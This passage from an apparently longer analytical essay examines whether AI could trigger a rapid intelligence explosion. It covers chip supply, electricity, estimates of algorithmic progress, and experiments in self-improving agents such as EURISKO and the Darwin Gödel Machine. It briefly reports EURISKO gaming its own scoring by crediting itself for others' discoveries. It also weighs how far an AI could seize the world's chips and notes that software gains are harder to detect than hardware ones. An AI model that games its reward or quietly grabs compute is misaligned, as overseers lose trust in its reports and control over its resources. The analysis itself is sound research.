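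Lead times also get longer as projects grow. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but spending $300 billion would require new fabs. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the predicted slowdown is not yet clear. Epoch AI sees some signs of it, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips.

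### AI as a chip designer

The best-known AI system for designing chips is Google's AlphaChip, which handles one part of the layout. It arranges a chip's large blocks, such as its memories, so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. It places the blocks one at a time, gets a score for the finished arrangement, and learns from many attempts. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. Google says it has used the method for several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

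Other researchers have disputed how well AlphaChip works. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. In 2023 the group reported that a commercial tool usually did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for which ones to keep. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-design software company Synopsys, published a further critique in 2024. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier designs that AlphaChip depends on, and had used far less computing power than Google did.

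Both sides may be right about their own tests. Google's chips work, but outsiders can't rerun Google's comparison with its own engineers because the TPU designs are secret. Anyone can rerun Kahng's comparison, but it tested a weaker version of the system.

Newer tools automate more of chip design. Software companies now sell AI agents that write and check circuit descriptions, and in 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified a circuit for an upcoming TPU. Claims about how much time these tools save come mostly from the companies that make or use them. The claims tend to cover single steps, and speeding up one step may barely shorten the whole project. If placing the circuit blocks takes two months of a thirty-month design, a tool that did it instantly would shorten the design by about 7%.

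### "Just make more GPUs"

Habryka suggested in 2023 making more GPUs, which needs no gain in efficiency, but Cannell thought supply was far too slow. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he wrote that new GPUs take months or years to arrive, and that fabs can't raise their output much within the weeks or months of a fast takeoff. He also didn't think an AI could rent or steal a vastly bigger machine, because training it would probably already have taken one of the largest supercomputers in the world, and none many orders of magnitude larger would exist. He guessed that only about a tenth of the world's high-end GPUs were available to rent, and put Nvidia's output at a few hundred thousand a year.

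Production has since far exceeded those numbers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the chips it helps Google produce, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in total by the end of 2025.

Because chips differ so much in computing power, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Its *AI chip sales* explains that the conversion compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, so a chip with 2.3 times that rate counts as 2.3. Real performance also depends on things like memory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has 1.5 million, more than the million GPUs Cannell allowed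 for the entire world.

His calculation of how fast an AI could train its successors with every GPU on Earth therefore needs updating. His GPUs were about as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 million would do about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP a day. On his upper estimate, the first step above human level would now take 17 hours instead of twelve days, and the next would take a week. With sixteen times as many chips, the AI gains only slightly more than one extra step, even if it could run all of them together at full speed.

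An AI could not multiply its share of the chips by very much, either, and certainly not enough to get ten thousand times as much computing power, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example did. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one of them had a third of that, its AI could get about twelve times as much computing power by taking over every working AI chip in the world, or roughly twice as much by renting a tenth of them.

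Building new chips is slower still. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. Even at the sixfold pace of 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips, it would take fifteen months. If the world's total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by less than 2% a week and about 8% a month.

Over several years, though, Habryka has a strong case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's researchers, quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, attribute this to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both increased 1.6-fold per year.

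Memory and electricity currently limit how quickly this growth can continue. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes almost entirely from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, when a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A new memory plant doesn't help much if TSMC can't make more processors, and vice versa.

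Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s would draw over 10 gigawatts of electricity. Cooling and other equipment roughly double this, to about 20. For comparison, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States and China have more room, but a developer still has to find a single site that can get a gigawatt or more.

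Ten times as much computing power would need about 200 gigawatts at the efficiency of those chips. If efficiency improved by 40% a year over the two and a half years it takes to build the new chips, and all the computing power ran at that improved efficiency, it would need about 86 gigawatts. So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

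### Three feedback loops

Besides the software loop, Forethought describes two hardware loops, in which AI improves either the technology of chips or their production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and the production loop last. Software also has the shortest delay and production the longest. The record above suggests rough lengths:

| Loop | What has to happen before a gain feeds back | Delay |
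|---|---|---|
| Software | Install new code or train a new model | Minutes to months |
| Chip technology | Finish a design, make it in existing fabs and install the chips | About a year or more |
| Chip production | Re-equip fabs or build new ones | About 2 to 5 years |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software for the same reason in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though they note that training runs can currently take three months or more.

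Forethought argues that if the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, AI could still cause an explosion by improving chip technology as well. This wouldn't require any new fabs. Dally's breakdown gives the idea some support, because most of Nvidia's gains came from design changes. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's chips add about 25% to existing computing power. If the same fabs could switch to a design ten times better, one quarter's output would more than triple the total. But Nvidia made its largest design gains by shrinking number formats and reducing overhead. Neither can shrink much further, so an AI would need to find new ideas that are just as good.

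One of Cannell's critics pointed out that AI can be dangerous even if only one of the loops runs. A weak software loop therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. But the critic's point gives little support to the idea of a takeoff within days, because only the software loop can run that fast.

Combining the software and chip feedback loops doesn't remove the delay in making better chips. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.8 more through software after three months and 0.3 more through better chips after two years. With software alone, improvements would eventually stop. With both loops, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so progress accelerates, but its rate doubles only about every five years. If software produced all 1.1 after three months, the rate would double in under two years.

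A hardware explosion would also be much harder to hide than a software one. Epoch AI already tracks the construction of large American data centres with satellite images and building permits, but a company could install a much better training program without anyone outside noticing.

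## Measurements of how much more software has done with the same computing power

Software seems to have improved faster than chips, even with humans doing all the research. How much faster is surprisingly hard to measure.

The usual method is to pick a level of performance and measure how much the training compute needed to reach it falls each year. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition. They re-implemented 15 published models and found that matching AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. Better algorithms look unimportant when the level is easy, because old methods can reach it with somewhat more compute, but they seem to explain nearly everything when the level is so hard that old methods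 might need an enormous amount.

Small differences in the yearly rate become large ones over a few years. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, after five years it will be 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If it falls tenfold each year, it will be 100,000 times lower, at 10^20 FLOP.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and its training data:

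L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. The paper represents better software by making each weight and each word of training text more effective by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If each weight and each word becomes 1.7 times as effective in a year, an equally good model needs about 2.9 times less compute (1.7 × 1.7). The paper's central estimate was very close to this, with the compute requirement halving about every eight months.

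A newer method combines many benchmarks, because models soon get nearly full marks on any single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F like this:

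C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the software. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

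The result is very sensitive to k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the yearly gain is 4.5-fold with a k of 0.20 and 12-fold with a k of 0.12. The paper's estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year, depending on the LLaMA family.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute. "Catch-up" progress is the reduction in the training compute others need to reach a level somebody has already reached.

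Anson Ho, the lead author of the first two papers, compared all of these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess, including post-training, was tenfold a year, though he said it could change from day to day.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models from 2012 to 2023, before post-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
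| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, mostly gains before post-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's review | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges come from the review and the Rosetta Stone paper, and some are 95% intervals while others are 80%.

These central estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of training. The oldest estimate leaves out post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. The estimates also differ in how they treat distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. That figure doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Including distilled models therefore makes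 software progress look faster, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded them. An AI that is already the best in the world has no better model to copy, so gains from distillation are little evidence of how fast it could improve.

The data are also sparse. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

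The statistical models need strong assumptions to make up for this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But the developers with the most chips may also have the best methods, which would make it hard to tell how much the chips and the methods each contributed. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

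I'd put more weight on the claim that software efficiency has grown several-fold a year than on any of the individual numbers.

### The few changes that explain most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models to try to find out where the gains came from. They put older versions of several parts into a small modern transformer, including the method of tracking word order, the method of keeping numbers in a workable range and the rule for adjusting weights. Most of the newer parts cut compute by less than half. The team also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, less than the 21.7 times expected if the separate gains had multiplied.

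The team didn't test better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network runs on each word. Adding generous estimates for these from other papers brings the total gain to about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of roughly 22,000-fold over about the same period, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

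Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. When the team trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the transformer improved faster as compute increased. By their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in its training compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the curves give these gains:

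| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× |

The second row refers to a mistake that researchers corrected in 2022. They had advised developers to use most extra compute for larger models, when model size and training data should have grown in equal proportion. The mistake did more harm as training runs got larger.

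Together, the three rows make about 3,400-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, and the first two supply more than ten of them.

The total is much less certain than it looks. The LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP each, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, while keeping the curves in agreement with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The two large changes remain the main source of progress throughout that range.

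Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A developer could therefore appear to have rapidly improving algorithms for years by buying more chips, without inventing anything.

### What happens if the chips stay fixed

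With a fixed stock of chips, a developer would keep the advantage that transformers already give it, but that advantage would no longer grow through larger training runs. Further gains would have to come from new ideas, better data or longer training runs. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, of which software supplies about 0.3 at constant compute. Taken at face value, these figures imply that freezing training compute would leave slightly more than half the current pace. But Ho and colleagues assume that software gains don't depend on scale, and say they lack the data to check this. If part of the 0.3 came from larger training runs, less than half would remain.

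Progress doesn't always need a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With the average k, that difference is equivalent to using about 28 times as much training compute. However, GPT-5 gets much of its advantage by reasoning at length before it answers, so some of the compute moves from training the model to running it.

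Finding new ideas may require a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a review and small experiments by his team at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain on a model with 165 million weights. Improvements that depend on scale, above all the transformer, can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to them. He gives multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, as an example of an idea that is easy to miss. It did little for the small models of 2019 but became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

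Conversely, Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An AI confined to small experiments would therefore discard some of the best ideas and waste effort on bad ones. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened without cheaper computation.

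Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that this limit is so tight. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the largest training runs have become too expensive for most developers. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top chips. This is true, but a company that stopped getting more chips would still have the ones it uses for those experiments.

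Gundlach's experiments give Davidson some support. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips from 2017 and were enough to show that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. However, the team already knew which two designs to compare and how to train them well. An AI searching for new designs would have to test many unpromising ones for each good one. But if it can often tell from small models which designs improve faster with scale, it needs far less compute than if it has to try every idea at full size.

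Another objection is that two big changes are too few to support a forecast. If such discoveries arrive at random at a steady average rate, finding two in eleven years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 18 months to one every 45 years. Automated researchers might also find them faster. Small improvements to the transformer haven't added up to much so far, but that record is very little help in predicting when somebody will replace the transformer.

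Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion. It counts against one if an AI can only make small improvements. But if an AI finds a design whose performance rises faster with computing power, the discovery would be valuable immediately because of today's large stock of chips.

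### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of data from that of training recipes by choosing a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes.

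The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset came from a much larger collection of pages, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, so the improvements overlap, much as the separate parts did in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han's yearly rate is about half the standard threefold estimate. They used small models, which wouldn't show any gains that depend on scale, and their benchmarks don't measure skills such as programming.

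Gains from better data may be smaller for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large one can absorb almost anything useful, and it needs so much text that strictly filtering the internet's limited supply would leave too little. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data from human experts and on training environments where models can practise tasks.

Even so, data may be the easiest part of AI research for an AI to speed up without more chips. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements were the kind that automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. An AI can also write new training examples, and in mathematics or programming it can often check them automatically. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage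 of data would slow an explosion without stopping it. The shortage would be most serious for jobs where the only way to learn whether something worked is to wait.

### Training a model and running it

An AI can finish its successor sooner or build a better one if training takes less computing power, and the same chips can run more copies of the AI if each copy needs less.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people often confuse the two. He notes that several well-known estimates of progress are three- or fourfold a year but measure different things. One finds that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. He thinks distillation explains most of this, because small models improve whenever there is a better large model to learn from. Distillation could therefore give an AI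 many more copies of something nearly as good as itself. To exceed its own ability, it could train a successor on answers it reached only after long thought, so that the successor reaches them quickly.

Training gains can also make a model need more computing power to run. Epoch AI estimates in its review that the first reasoning models had roughly ten times the training efficiency of their predecessors on some science and mathematics benchmarks. These models gain this efficiency by writing out long chains of reasoning, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run fewer copies at once.

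Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small open-source project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. The split is a guess, but if the hardware figure is right, software improvements cut the training cost about 100-fold in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. GPT-2's performance is very easy to match by current standards, which may be why this rate is much lower than the estimates for leading models.

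### How much room is left

Fast progress in the past doesn't show how long it can continue. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that in the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families of computer algorithms then known, and that the share fell in later decades. Some of those algorithms had already reached a proven optimum. For others, researchers may have already found the easy improvements. Nobody has proved an optimum for learning to do research, so arguments about how much improvement remains rely on analogies.

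Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that little room remains for software to do more with the same computing power. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and human researchers then rediscovered the same general solution. He thinks this makes a dramatically better design unlikely. He also compares AI with video games, where programmers got almost everything out of each new console within a few years, and no one will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. He says in a footnote that he has found room for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (an OOM is an order of magnitude), but expects to need much of it just to reach powerful human-level AI.

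The evolutionary argument is weaker than it sounds. It may show that neural networks are the right general approach, but some neural networks are far more efficient than others. On Gundlach's curves, the transformer is hundreds of times more efficient than the LSTM at the 2023 scale. In 2016, after nearly two decades of work on LSTMs, someone could have made the same argument that no much better network was left to find.

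People who think software can still become much more efficient often point out that humans learn from far less data than models do. A well-read adult has encountered perhaps a few hundred million words, while leading models train on many trillions. Cannell agrees that current models need orders of magnitude more data than a brain. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data.

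But learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less computation. At Cannell's rate of 10^14 synaptic operations a second, a brain does 10^23 in 32 years, or 10^25 if skipped operations are counted. The higher total is about what he thinks it took to train GPT-4. On those figures, a brain uses much more computation than a model for each word it meets. If a model needed 10^27 FLOP to match a human researcher, it would use 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. Treating that difference as possible software improvement assumes that a program could learn as efficiently as a brain does, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

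Cannell, who thinks that human ability levels off at the top, suggested that people differ because harmful mutations hold most of them back. A later commenter replied that genetic studies point instead to many common gene variants, each with a small effect, much as with height. If so, no one has ever had nearly all the favourable variants, and brains could be better than the best human ones so far, though this doesn't show how much better a program could be.

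The measurements fit Cannell's console analogy better than his evolutionary argument. In Patel and Han's tests at small, fixed scales, where researchers have had years to experiment, new training recipes brought gains of only about 24% a year. The largest gains came when more computing power made a different design worthwhile, as a new console did for games. But the analogy also suggests that developers have not yet made full use of their newest chips, because total computing power has been growing so quickly. If that growth stopped now, they would still have several years of improvements to find.

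If human researchers needed five years to find the software improvements and the yearly rate stayed the same, the total gain would be about 10-fold at Patel and Han's rate, 243-fold at the standard estimate of threefold a year, and 100,000-fold at Ho's best guess. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to achieve that last gain, five orders of magnitude, within a year. But Ho's estimate comes from a period in which the computing power available for training and experiments kept growing.

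## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite code, including their own

Human researchers found nearly all past gains in software efficiency. Researchers have let AI systems edit code and measured the results to learn whether these systems can find further gains, and whether each gain helps them find another.

The idea is much older than language models. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program whose knowledge consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored them in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so one heuristic could rewrite another. In 1981 EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under changed rules. But Lenat checked its output and threw out the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

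EURISKO was poor at judging its own changes. It scored each heuristic's worth and raised the score when the heuristic helped produce something valuable. One heuristic reached a high score by adding its own name to the list of heuristics responsible for other discoveries. Good new heuristics also became harder to find. Lenat concluded that the program lacked the general knowledge to tell a sensible idea from a silly one, and spent the following decades building a database of common sense.

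In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. It would hold a complete description of its own code and its goal, and spend part of its time searching for a mathematical proof that rewriting its code would serve the goal better than carrying on unchanged. It would make a rewrite only after finding such a proof, so every rewrite would be an improvement, including rewrites of the part that searches for proofs.

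A Gödel machine changes its code only when it can prove the change is an improvement, and such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests for a programming agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the rest of the setup, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Nobody knows how to prove in advance that it will help. Neither EURISKO nor the Gödel machine produced improvements that kept leading to more, because EURISKO couldn't reliably tell which of its many changes were good, and a Gödel machine would in practice hardly ever make a change.

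### Editing the program around a fixed model

Language models made a practical compromise possible because they can propose code edits that often work. The system can test each edit instead of proving anything about it.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023. It starts with a short "improver" program that takes another program, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. The improver could not change the language model itself. With GPT-4 the improver got better, and some versions used search methods such as genetic algorithms, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse on average.

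Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is a larger version of the same idea, with much better controls. It edits a programming agent made of a language model and the scaffold around it. The main measure is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real software project and a bug report, then runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or replace only whole files. It solved 20% of the tasks.

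The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. A full cycle goes like this:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It suggests one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
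3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it still works as an editor of code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The formula for picking parents gives each agent a weight, calculated by taking a term that rises steeply with the agent's score and dividing it by 1 + n, where n is the number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that scores 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also drops to 0.05, so the search is about as likely to pick the weaker one.

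Individual edits were modest. One edit behind the best agent checks whether an attempt changed nothing or changed only the project's tests, since neither can fix a bug. If so, it resets the files and lets the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. Other edits let the agent view a few lines at a time, replace a single piece of text, or produce several solutions and have a model choose between them.

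After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The team also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores below come from the smaller sample of tasks that guided the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (sample) |
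|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Search always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require recursion.

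The 11 points are also uncertain. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while this control cost $10,000, though the team says the control's gains had tapered off early. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the highest score among dozens of agents is usually due partly to luck. But chance can't explain the whole rise, because three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

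The recursion also seems to have made the system slightly better at improving itself. In the full system, 51% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits. Better agents were less likely to break the code they were changing.

It is harder to say how much of this was a gain in software efficiency, because the benchmark counts solved tasks without adjusting for the computation used. The better agents generally cost more to run, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent that makes several attempts and picks the best owes part of its score to extra computation.

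The edits carried over to other models unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best SWE-bench agent, up from 19% in the starting agent. But the agent from the Polyglot run, whose search had used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of what the Polyglot search found seems to have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

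The team stopped after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, and doesn't know whether a longer run would have produced a better agent. The best open-source agent that people had designed around the same model solved 51% of the same tasks, and the team's best agent had roughly caught up with it by the end of the run. That fits the assumption in *Audit the Scaffold* that a given set of weights has a best achievable quality, although one run isn't enough to determine what that limit is. The weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

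### Making the improver editable

Later systems have tried to improve the search itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* starts from the finding that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It therefore chooses which agents to build on by estimating how well their descendants score, and it reports better results than earlier methods. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, edits its own tools while working on a task.

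*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more basic limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is that a fixed procedure writes its requests for improvement. The system can get better at improving itself only because its task and its self-editing are both programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at editing its own code. A hyperagent puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into one program, and can rewrite both.

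On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots. Some of its edits changed the improvement procedure, for example by adding a memory of earlier attempts and tracking which changes had helped.

The most interesting test moved a hyperagent from those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It was good at producing better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of it that makes improvements. This is better evidence of a system improving its ability to improve than anything in the 2025 experiment. But the underlying models, the tasks and the scoring were still fixed, as was the choice of parents in the main experiments. The paper says that its results don't establish self-accelerating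 improvement.

### Editing training code

Other systems edit training code, which can change the weights of the next model. Researchers usually test these systems on a very small model so that each training run takes minutes.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to about three, a 15-fold gain on unchanged hardware. In 2025 researchers at Meta turned the contest into *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each of its 19 tasks, an AI agent starts with one record-holding program and tries to match the speed of the next record. Agents at the time struggled to do so, even with detailed hints about what the human contestants had changed.

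A year later, the company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over NanoGPT training settings and reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a survey of such experiments by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The same survey lists Autoresearch, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a small model in a short loop, with an automatic score for every trial. Another system, AIDE2, edits the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks.

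These loops are fast because each trial is small. At five minutes a trial, an agent can run 288 a day. But the more trials a search runs, the more often it will keep a change that did well by chance.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company gives to each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, but the faster version must still pass the tests that show it works correctly. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

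| | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3× |
| Skilled human researcher, after 4 to 8 hours | about 4× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52× |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an AI can get large gains from unchanged hardware. It clearly can if the starting program is slow enough. Anthropic says little about the starting code, but warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement that code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. If Claude left the amount of arithmetic unchanged, the original program must have been using less than 2% of the machine's capacity. If Claude reduced it, some of the original arithmetic was unnecessary. Either way, the original program wasted a lot of computation or capacity, as did the Python program that Leiserson made 53,000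 times faster.

The comparison with a person also needs care, because four to eight hours is how long a skilled researcher needs to reach 4×, not how long it takes the researcher to run out of ideas. Claude's 52× is 5.7 doublings and the human's 4× is two, which is still a big difference. The rise from 3× to 52× in eleven months is also hard to dismiss because every model did the same task.

But the speed-ups didn't build on each other, because each Claude model started with the original slow program rather than its predecessor's faster version. The speed-ups grew because the models improved. Anthropic's staff trained those models, with growing help from Claude, but this exercise didn't make any of them train faster. If Anthropic gave the 52× program back to Claude, most of the waste would already be gone.

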